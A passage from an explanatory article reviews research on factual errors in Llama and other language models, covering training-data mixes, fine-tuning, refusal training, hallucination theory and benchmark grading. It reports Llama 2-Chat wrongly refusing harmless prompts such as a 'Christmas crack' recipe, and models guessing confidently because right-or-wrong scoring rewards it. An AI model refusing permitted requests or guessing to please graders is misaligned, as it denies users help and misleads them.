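The team chose the overall proportions by training small models on several candidate mixes, predicting how a large model would do on each, and then testing a larger model on the most promising one. The final mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Llama 3 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so about 7.8 trillion were general knowledge, almost four times as much as Llama 2's entire training text.

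The mix also changed during training. Meta added more recent web pages in the later stages to update the model's knowledge, and reduced the weight of text it had come to consider low quality. At the end, it increased the weight of the best sources. The published results for such late additions concern mathematics. Training briefly on practice problems raised the 8B model's score on one set of school problems by 24%, while the 405B model hardly improved. The Llama Team gives no comparable figures for factual recall.

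### False text and misleading associations

Language models can repeat falsehoods from their training text, such as the myths that TruthfulQA tests for. The HALoGEN project has traced some models' errors to their training text. Better sources should reduce such errors.

Accurate text can also cause errors. A model learns which names and phrases tend to occur together, and it can answer from these associations instead of from the question or document it is given. McKenna, Li and colleagues demonstrated this with LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They gave each model a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Each prompt began with four solved examples, because the models did little better than chance without them.

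In one original item, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers replaced the premise with a random one that used the same names, "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion is still true, but it no longer follows from the premise. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown.

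LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly label a random premise as supporting a conclusion when it had labeled that conclusion true. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises did support their conclusions, so some answers counted as errors were correct. This would explain the ratios only if such cases were concentrated among the conclusions the models had labeled true.

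In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues took valid inferences and changed only the names. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the inference is still valid when "India" is replaced with "Helsinki" and "rice" with "Granny Smith apples". The table shows the percentage of valid inferences that each model recognised.

| Names used | LLaMA 65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
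| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Real but rare in news text | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Real and common in news text | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

All three models were worse at judging statements with common names than statements with rare ones, even though neither set was likely to appear in their training text. Extra text about a subject helps a model recall facts about it, but this result complicates the case for giving popular subjects more weight.

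The models also relied on how common the phrases were. Specific terms are usually rarer than general ones, and inferences often go from the specific to the general, as from "consists chiefly of alcohol" to "contains alcohol". When placeholders replaced the names and the premise was unrelated to the conclusion, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to wrongly accept the conclusion if the premise's phrase was rarer than the conclusion's. McKenna and colleagues estimated phrase frequencies from Google's collection of scanned books, which may differ from the models' training text.

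Such tendencies can make a model look competent until they lead to the wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, LLaMA scored 65.5 on items where its memory of the conclusion favored the right answer and 8.1 on items where it favored the wrong one. On an older set of inference questions, LLaMA's score fell less, from 62.1 to 37.4, and PaLM's fell only slightly, from 87.1 to 83.4.

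McKenna and colleagues attribute the biases to pretraining, since LLaMA and PaLM had no other training. That is reasonable, though they did not test it by varying the training text. They also measured a special kind of error, in which a model wrongly accepts that a conclusion follows from a given text, even though the conclusion itself may well be true. The risk is that a user supplies a document, such as a company's staff rules, and the model answers from what other texts say about such rules. Telling the models to ignore what they had memorized made little difference.

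*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes a related effect that could cause factual errors. Yin and colleagues found that more frequent facts suppress the recall of related but rarer ones, an effect called "knowledge overshadowing". This might explain why Llama 2 credited the famous judge Joseph Story with so many opinions that others had written. Removing false pages would not prevent such an error, because the pages about Story are accurate.

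### Experiments that change the mix

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how the mix affects recall by changing the share of a source while controlling everything else. They mixed biographies of invented people, modelled on those used by Allen-Zhu and Li, with educational web pages and trained Pythia models on the result. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with the exact answer.

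Accuracy stayed near zero until the biographies made up a large enough share of the training text, and then it rose. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, got almost nothing right when the biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the text. At 40%, it got 80% right. A model with 70 million parameters and fewer biographies to learn stayed near zero up to 25% and improved steadily only above 30%. Accuracy jumped in a similar way in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

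Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With the share held at 20%, the small model's accuracy stayed near zero even after its training was extended to 512 billion tokens, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. In earlier experiments that trained models only on biographies, 1,000 exposures were enough for the models to fill their capacity. The number of exposures is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned unless one also knows what else it was learning.

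Forgetting between exposures is an unlikely explanation, since each biography came round about every 170 million tokens. Gu and colleagues argue instead that the facts compete with the web text for limited capacity. Suppose biographies make up a share *r* of the text and a given fact has probability *p* of appearing within that share. Storing one more bit about the fact then reduces the average prediction error in proportion to *r* × *p*. Let *g* be the reduction in error on web text from spending that bit on general patterns of language. A model that uses its capacity as well as possible stores the fact only if

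*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × *g*.

In a small model, *g* is large because the model still has many useful patterns to learn. Larger models have already stored the most valuable patterns, so *g* is lower and rarer facts become worth storing. If all the biographies are equally common, they become worth storing at the same model size, which produces the jump.

The theory predicts how the minimum frequency falls with model size. To test this, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies different frequencies, kept their total share at 1%, and found the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold was proportional to the model's size raised to the power −1.152, close to the predicted −1.283. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

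That experiment also shows why the 30% threshold does not apply to LLaMA's 4.5% of Wikipedia. The model learned frequent biographies even when all of them together made up 1% of the text. Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears relative to the model's size, and the LLaMA models were far larger than 410 million parameters. Real facts also appear in several sources at once and differ in how hard they are to learn, so a sharp jump in how much of an encyclopedia a model learns is unlikely, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

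The researchers also looked for the pattern in real models, including Llama 2. Using PopQA, a test of facts about subjects of varying popularity, they found the popularity above which each model answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this popularity was generally lower for larger models. This supports the link between a model's size and the rarity of the facts it can recall, but it is weak evidence for a sudden threshold, because a model whose accuracy rose smoothly with popularity would also pass 60% at some point.

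If a model must see a fact a minimum number of times to learn it, removing some facts and repeating the rest more often can sometimes increase how many it learns. Gu and colleagues found that the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up as much as 30% of the training text. When they removed half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, accuracy reached 37%. Accuracy was 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but nearly zero when they kept 62.5%, because each biography then appeared too rarely.

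Another remedy was to restate facts briefly. Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, with paraphrases, and added one-line entries giving a name, birth date and occupation. They kept the total share of this material in the training data at 10%. When the short entries were 10% as long as the original biographies, a model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. Up-sampling "factual sources", as Meta said it did, could therefore mean several things with very different effects, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

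Labelling good sources may also help. Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk text sharply reduced the number of useful facts a model stored, then repeated the experiment with a special marker at the start of each useful passage. With the marker and 300 exposures per fact, the model stored about as much as it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li propose putting the web address, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every page so that a model could learn which sites are rich in facts without anyone identifying them in advance. Touvron and colleagues don't mention such labels when they describe the LLaMA 1 data.

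Because of the threshold, developers who choose a mix by testing small models, as Meta did for Llama 3, may undervalue a useful source. A small model below the threshold learns nothing from a source that a large one might learn well, so the source looks worthless. Meta also tested its selected mix on a larger model, which reduces this risk for that mix but would not bring back a mix already rejected after the small-model tests.

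Weighting whole sources may be too coarse. *Topic Over Source* (2025) found that adjusting the weights of topics consistently gave better results than adjusting the weights of sources, because each source contains both useful and less useful topics. The largest gain, 1.74%, came from up-sampling science, relationships and health together. Only three of the nine test tasks concerned general knowledge, so the figure doesn't measure factual recall alone.

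Reasoning material also takes up capacity that a model could use to store facts. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish arbitrary facts, which a model must memorize, from facts that follow from others by a rule. A person's birth city is arbitrary, for example, but their country of birth follows from it. For arbitrary facts, they prove that when true claims are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones, a model that accepts every true claim must also accept some false ones. If its scores carry an average of *b* bits of information per fact, it must accept at least a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the false claims, which is about 3% for 5 bits. A stricter cut-off lets the model reject more false claims, but it will then reject some true ones as well.

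In experiments, adding facts that followed from rules did not necessarily help a model tell true arbitrary facts from false ones, and more complex rules could increase the capacity it needed. This competition for capacity was weaker in larger models. Mathematics, reasoning and code made up 42% of Llama 3's training text. If the same competition occurs in real models, that text probably reduced the 8B version's factual knowledge more than the 405B version's.

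## How fine-tuning changes what a model asserts

Pretraining largely determines which facts a model stores. Post-training adds few new ones, but it changes when the model answers or declines and how confident its answers sound. Developers can therefore raise or lower the number of factual errors without changing much of what the model stores.

### Higher scores from the same base models

Touvron and colleagues tested each size of Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, the test of popular myths, before and after chat training. Their results give an idea of how large the effect can be. The table shows the percentage of answers that were true and the percentage that were both true and informative.

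| Size | True, base | True, chat | Both, base | Both, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.53 | 60.59 | 33.29 | 57.04 |
| 13B | 45.65 | 65.73 | 41.86 | 62.18 |
| 34B | 46.14 | 70.01 | 43.45 | 67.20 |
| 70B | 53.37 | 67.07 | 50.18 | 64.14 |

Chat training led the 70B model to give about 114 more true and informative answers out of 817. This closed about half the gap between the model and ChatGPT, which scored 78.46%.

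The Llama 2 7B chat model outscored the 70B base model on TruthfulQA, although it almost certainly stores fewer facts. On Meta's closed-book quizzes, the 7B base model averaged 48.9% and the 70B base model 63.6%. The 7B chat model's lead on TruthfulQA must therefore come mainly from how it answers.

Not every kind of fine-tuning has this effect. In the same tests, the fine-tuned version of Falcon 7B gave more true answers than its base model (41.0% against 29.0%). But fewer of its answers were informative, and its combined score rose by only two points.

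Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 1 on 12 sets of example instructions and answers. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots that users had posted online, was one of the most effective sets for truthfulness. Fine-tuning on it raised the 65B model's combined score from 31.2% to 63.5%, the highest of any LLaMA model they fine-tuned. The same base model scored 48.71% in Meta's test, so this 32-point gain is not comparable with Llama 2 70B's 14-point gain there.

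ShareGPT contains at most about 200 million tokens of answers, roughly one seven-thousandth of the 1.4 trillion tokens that Meta used to pretrain the 65B model. Fine-tuning on so little text can add relatively few new facts, and scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. After fine-tuning, the model's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU rose from 58.7% to 61.3% with no examples in the prompt and fell from 63.3% to 62.8% with five.

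After fine-tuning, the score on closed-book questions in 11 languages fell from 18.1 to 9.8. The score also fell, from 56.8 to 31.6, when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so forgotten facts can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data had too little text in languages other than English. Long, chatty answers probably lost points too, since the scoring compares the words of each answer with those of a short reference.

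Two of the 12 sets, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, allow a cleaner comparison because they contain the same 52,002 prompts. Alpaca's answers come from InstructGPT, and GPT4-Alpaca's come from GPT-4. The table shows how fine-tuning on each set affected LLaMA 13B, in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | True | Informative | Both | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 95.1 | 26.2 | 42.3 |
| Alpaca | 39.9 | 99.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 |
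| GPT4-Alpaca | 69.0 | 87.5 | 56.7 | 46.9 |

Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers instead of InstructGPT's raised the combined TruthfulQA score by 17 points but the MMLU score by only 2. The share of informative answers fell by 12 points, which suggests that the model had picked up GPT-4's more cautious manner. A general habit of doubting the question would explain more of the TruthfulQA gain than the few myths that GPT-4's answers may have corrected directly. That habit helps on TruthfulQA, where the right answer is often that a belief is false, but it would not help a model name the author of a book.

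Too much caution can also lower a model's score on this test. After training on ShareGPT, the 33B model gave true answers 81.4% of the time, the highest share among the fine-tuned LLaMA models, but only 71.0% of its answers were informative. Its combined score was 52.5%, below the 13B model's 60.0%.

### What human preferences reward

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the model's final human evaluation, Meta asked raters which answer was more helpful while also being "safe and honest", but raters can't always tell whether an answer is true. They preferred Llama 2-Chat 70B to ChatGPT on factual questions. Touvron and colleagues found that in some cases both models were right and the raters had preferred Llama's style. They warned that the result did not indicate either model's hallucination rate.

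Model judges have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their fine-tuned models' answers with an older OpenAI model's. A model's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct words or word pieces in its answers. Longer answers may well be more useful, but they contain more claims that could be false.

Training on preferences also made Llama 2-Chat's answers to the same factual question more alike. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts, at 15 levels of randomness. Over successive rounds of training, the factual answers became less varied, while answers to creative prompts such as "Write a poem" kept much of their variety.

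This is useful when the answer is right, but it may also help explain why the 13B chat model so often repeated the same wrong answer in Dahl and colleagues' study of court cases.

Safety training can itself cause false statements. Llama 2-Chat refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and called it "a dangerous and illegal drug". Meta wrote 210 harmless prompts containing similarly alarming words, and the model wrongly refused 15–27% of them, with the rate rising as the share of safety data grew. It wrongly refused at most about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. These refusals were unrelated to uncertainty, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model can identify questions it would answer wrongly.

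### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The example answers used in fine-tuning often contain facts that the base model never learned. Some researchers suspected that training a model to reproduce such answers would teach it to make claims that have no basis in what it learned in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model.

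They used short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Benedict located?" (the answer is Hubbard County). To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | Result | Share of questions |
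|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten most probable answers were right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some of the ten were right | 23% |
| Weakly known | None of the ten was right, but some sampled answers were | 17% |
| Unknown | All 170 attempts were wrong | 36% |

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on questions about facts not in its set. A copy could answer these questions only from what it had learned in pretraining.

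The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at that point, the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Those facts had done almost no harm, and removing them from the data made little difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training data, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. The drop was bigger when the training data contained more unknown facts.

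The damage is easiest to see when all the training facts come from one category. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
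| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model had learned them, but it failed on 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every set of examples.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a linear equation. If *K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set, its accuracy on the test is about

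36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*.

The equation therefore predicts an accuracy of 44.2% after the model has fully learned a set of known facts, and 28.6% after it has fully learned a set of unknown ones. It accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar equation, with coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0, fitted the results on types of question that were not in the training set. Learning unfamiliar locations could thus make the model worse at naming the founders of companies, which suggests that it had developed a general tendency to answer without knowledge.

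Another possible cause is that the model gives newly learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even where they are irrelevant. It also argues that earlier experiments mixed several types of knowledge in the training data, making it hard to tell which type causes the errors.

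Training on "maybe known" facts gave the highest accuracy, about 3 points above training on "highly known" ones. Most of the gain came from other facts that the model had previously produced only some of the time. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a model's recall of stored facts as well as change its style.

The most useful result for later models came from changing the labels. Gekhman and colleagues took a set that was half known and half unknown, and replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". They published the accuracy on attempted questions and the share attempted, which together give these percentages of all questions:

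| Label on unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | Early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 13.9 |
| Real answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0.0 | −22.4 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 | 13.1 |

With early stopping, the new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, from 57.0% to 22.4%. They also lowered accuracy by almost 7 points, because the model declined some questions it would otherwise have got right. The version without the new labels looks better on accuracy alone, although both came from the same base model.

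The study used one model and short-answer questions, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Fifty passes is also extreme. Wang and colleagues used two for their assistants, so the damage in ordinary fine-tuning is probably smaller.

### How Meta taught Llama 3 to decline

Meta applied this research to Llama 3. Meta's stated principle was that post-training should help a model "know what it knows", not try to add knowledge. Meta therefore had to find questions that Llama 3 would get wrong, and it used Llama 3 itself for most of this work.

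1. Meta took a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about the passage.
3. Llama 3 then answered the question several times.
4. Llama 3, acting as judge, compared each answer with the passage and marked it right or wrong.
5. It also graded how informative each answer was.
6. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, and Meta used it as the example answer in training.

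Suppose a passage gives Graz as the birthplace of a minor chemist. If the model answers "Vienna", "Linz" and "Vienna" when asked where the chemist was born, every answer is specific and wrong, so the method trains the model to say that it doesn't know. The method does not call for a refusal if the model usually answers "Graz", or if it says only that the chemist was European, which is too vague to be a confident falsehood.

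The advantage of using pretraining passages rather than a quiz is that the model has had a chance to learn each fact. Meta could therefore sort facts by whether the model could produce them, and train it to answer or decline accordingly. The model then has to generalise from these examples to the millions of questions Meta never tried. A study that Gekhman and colleagues cite gives some reason to expect this. It found that a model fine-tuned on made-up answers to unfamiliar questions makes up answers to other unfamiliar questions, while a model fine-tuned on refusals refuses.

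The method can introduce errors because a passage may be false or Llama 3 may misjudge an answer. Meta acknowledged the first problem and added a limited amount of human-labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Meta's description also does not say where it set the limit between the two clear cases, such as for a model that gives the right answer half the time.

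Meta published no comparison with a version of Llama 3 trained without these refusals. Llama 3.1 8B later declined to answer 83% of the short Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, which fits the aim of the refusal training, but other parts of its post-training may have contributed.

### Why base models make errors even with perfect data

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that better pretraining can't remove errors about some facts, even if every sentence in the training text is true. This makes refusal training more important.

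Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as whether a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the others.

The last assumption is calibration, which here means that the probability with which the model generates a piece of information matches, on average, how often such information occurs in real text. This differs from the usual sense, in which confidence matches accuracy. Pretraining pushes a model towards the kind of calibration assumed here, because it trains the model to predict text accurately.

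The argument starts from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the factual statements in the training text state facts that occur there only once, then about 20% of the factual statements in new text will state facts missing from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to new statements. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more are false, so nearly all the new statements it generates are false.

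In at least 99% of possible training sets, the hallucination rate *H*, here the share of generated text that contains a false statement, satisfies

*H* ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*E* − 7/√*n*.

*M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents *n*. *C* measures how far the model is from calibration. *F* is the number of facts of the kind in question, and *E* is the number of similar false statements.

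The bound is useful only if false statements far outnumber true ones. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so 300*F*/*E* is about 0.82. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so it gives no guarantee.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved a stronger version that also allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know". Its corresponding term is 2/*E*, where *E* is now the number of wrong answers to one question. For birthdays, this term is only about 0.005. If a perfectly calibrated model has 100 million training examples and 20% of birthdays appear once, it must give a false answer at least 18% of the time.

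Kalai and colleagues' more general argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. They consider a collection that is half true statements and half random false ones, and use a language model to sort it by calling a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts, minus small terms for calibration and for the ratio of valid to false answers. If the training text doesn't include a person's birthday, no sorter can do better than chance, an error rate of 50%. The model's error rate when it writes about such birthdays must then be close to 100%, unless it declines to answer.

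Both papers hold that hallucination is avoidable, although the title of the 2023 paper is easy to misread as saying otherwise. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in the papers' sense, because it does not reproduce the range of real text. Post-training can also reduce hallucination by giving up some calibration. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after post-training. Those tests measured calibration in the ordinary sense, so they support the theory only indirectly.

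A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only errors about facts that appear once in the training text. It is also a minimum, so real models can do much worse. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in many places, so their theory doesn't explain why models often invent references. They suggest that limited capacity may be responsible. Kandpal and colleagues likewise found that BLOOM often missed facts that appeared several times in its training text.

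### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to decline questions they can't answer, yet chat models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Llama 4 Scout, when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, gave a plausible title, the wrong university and a date six years too late.

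One explanation for why models guess is that developers test them on plain accuracy. Declining to answer scores zero, while a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing never lowers the expected score. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will still score higher than a model that declines every time.

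Now let a wrong answer cost *c* points. The expected score of a guess becomes *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 9 points | 90% |

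The paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer with some false details.

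Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding to the existing hallucination tests would help while the best-known tests reward guessing. They propose that the best-known tests penalise wrong answers and state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before answering. The same model can then answer freely when the threshold is 50% and cautiously when it is 90%. If the penalty is unstated, the test favours whichever model's level of caution happens to suit it.

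The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that test scores cause the guessing. Proving that would require training similar models under different grading rules. Gekhman and colleagues came close with their "I don't know" labels, which made a model decline far more often, but they changed the training examples, not the scores a developer was trying to maximise. Llama 3 also shows that a company can train a model to decline even when the main tests give no credit for it.

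Human preferences are another plausible cause. Chat training often rewards answers that people or judge models rate highly, and a penalty on SWE-bench would not change those ratings.

Stating a confidence threshold for answers also works only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. In the legal study, Llama 2's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. A model that is 90% sure of a false answer will give it even when a mistake loses it several points.

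### Errors on facts that a model can recall

Models also sometimes fail on questions when they have the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model may choose Einstein because it associates him so strongly with the theory that it in effect ignores the word "not".

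Hu and colleagues tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in eight configurations, without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the two names were the only options. They also asked about the deciding facts separately, and in many cases a model that chose the wrong scientist answered those questions correctly.

A second set of 500 questions needed only everyday knowledge. In a similar example from the paper, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. On the full set, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

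These results are consistent with both of Kalai's papers, which allow for other causes of error, but they expose a gap in the kind of refusal training Meta used for Llama 3. That method checks whether a model can answer a direct question about a passage. A model could pass the check for every fact about Fermi and Einstein and still combine those facts wrongly. Calderon and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which often failed to recall facts they had stored.

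Hu and colleagues designed their questions to steer models toward a familiar association, so the error rates reveal little about ordinary use. The questions also forced a choice between two options, so a model could not decline to answer. Their mathematical explanation is weaker than their experiments because it assumes that, once a prompt has named two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change the model's relative preference between them. Under that assumption, the model favors the more common association almost by definition. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the two candidates often appeared together in the training data, in which case the model may use the deciding fact correctly.

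## Tests that put several generations through the same questions

The most direct evidence on whether later models make fewer factual errors comes from studies that ask old and new models the same questions and grade the answers the same way, because chat training, prompts and judges all affect factual scores. The few such studies found clear progress on some tasks and almost none on others.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3 on nine tasks

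The broadest comparison is *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which put 10,923 prompts to 14 models. The models included chat versions of Llama 2 in three sizes and Llama 3 in two, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA 1. For most tasks, a program or a judge model checked each unit of an answer, such as a claim or the title of a reference, against a source chosen for the task. For references, the source was the index of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

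Six of the nine tasks call for an answer. The table gives the average percentage of units that failed the check, leaving out refusals.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages in Python code | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Summaries | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Simplified texts | 9 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Biographies | 51 | 51 | 34 | 45 | 35 |
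| Yes-or-no questions | 57 | 58 | 84 | 89 | 87 |
| Counting and listing | 83 | 78 | 81 | 86 | 69 |
| Average | 35 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 34 |

On average, Llama 3 8B did worse than Llama 2 7B, and Llama 3 70B did only slightly better than Llama 2 70B. Most of the smaller model's decline comes from the yes-or-no questions, which ask whether a number such as 7,411 is prime, whether any senator from a given state went to a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The right answer is "yes" for every number and "no" for every senator and flight question, so the score depends heavily on whether a model tends to answer "yes" or "no" when it is unsure. GPT-4 got 86% wrong, while random guessing would get about 50% wrong. The best score, 39% wrong, came from RedPajama 3B, one of the weakest models in the study. Without these questions, the average error is 31% for Llama 2 7B and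 30% for Llama 3 8B, and 26% for Llama 2 70B and 24% for Llama 3 70B.

The differences on summaries and simplified texts are too small to mean much. GPT-3.5 judged these tasks, and its labels differed from human labels on 8–9% of sampled claims, which is about as high as the error rates it measured.

Llama 3 70B improved on Llama 2 70B at writing biographies in a way that the error rates don't show. It declined to write only 2% of them, compared with 35% for Llama 2, while about a third of the claims failed the check for both models. Ravichander and colleagues also calculated a "utility" score, which counts a refusal as zero when a task calls for an answer. On biographies, the score rose from 43% for Llama 2 to 64% for Llama 3. If Llama 2 mostly declined to write about obscure people, Llama 3 wrote about a harder set of subjects without making a larger share of errors.

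In the other three tasks, the model should decline because the request assumes something false. One prompt is a request for academic references showing that chloroquine can cure the coronavirus. Another is a question about the "famous meeting" between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. A third is a request for two continents with the letter "v" in their names. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered anyway.

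| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References for false claims | 82 | 80 | 81 | 77 | 73 |
| Impossible meetings | 0 | 27 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Lists with too few real items | 50 | 95 | 80 | 52 | 55 |
| Average | 44 | 67 | 54 | 45 | 43 |

The 70B model improved here, while the smallest models of the two generations did about equally well. The gain on references is larger than it appears in the table. When Llama 2 70B supplied references, 77% of the titles were not in the index, compared with 56% for Llama 3 70B. The average share of invented titles across all prompts, counting a refusal as no invention, fell from about 62% to 41%. The test did not check whether the real papers supported the false claim, so a real title is not necessarily a good answer.

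The results for impossible meetings may be somewhat unreliable because Llama 2 70B judged the answers, including its own. Its judgments matched human labels on 83% of a sample.

In summaries by Alpaca, a model from early 2023, 70% of the claims had no support in the text, compared with 4% for Llama 2 7B. Alpaca also treated 87% of the impossible meetings as real, while Llama 2 7B did so for none. The two base models scored within a few points of each other on Meta's own knowledge tests, so most of this difference probably comes from Meta's much more extensive post-training. The gap was smaller on biographies, which depend more on stored facts, with 61% for Alpaca and 51% for Llama 2 7B.

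GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still did better than every Llama model on both groups of tasks. GPT-4 averaged 29% on the tasks that call for an answer and wrongly answered 29% of the prompts it should have declined.

### Tracing errors to the training text

Ravichander and colleagues also searched large collections of training text to see where the errors might have come from. They sorted errors into three types:

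- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the training text contained the false statement, or a true one that became false out of context.
- Type C: the text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one, so the model made something up by overgeneralising.

An error can belong to both of the first two types. For example, a collection may contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya.

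The researchers could search the actual training text only for OLMo, whose developers had published it. For the Llama models they searched C4, one of LLaMA 1's sources, but Meta has not said whether it used C4 for Llama 2 or Llama 3. A fact missing from C4 may therefore have been elsewhere in a model's training text, and a matching page in C4 may not have been used to train the model.

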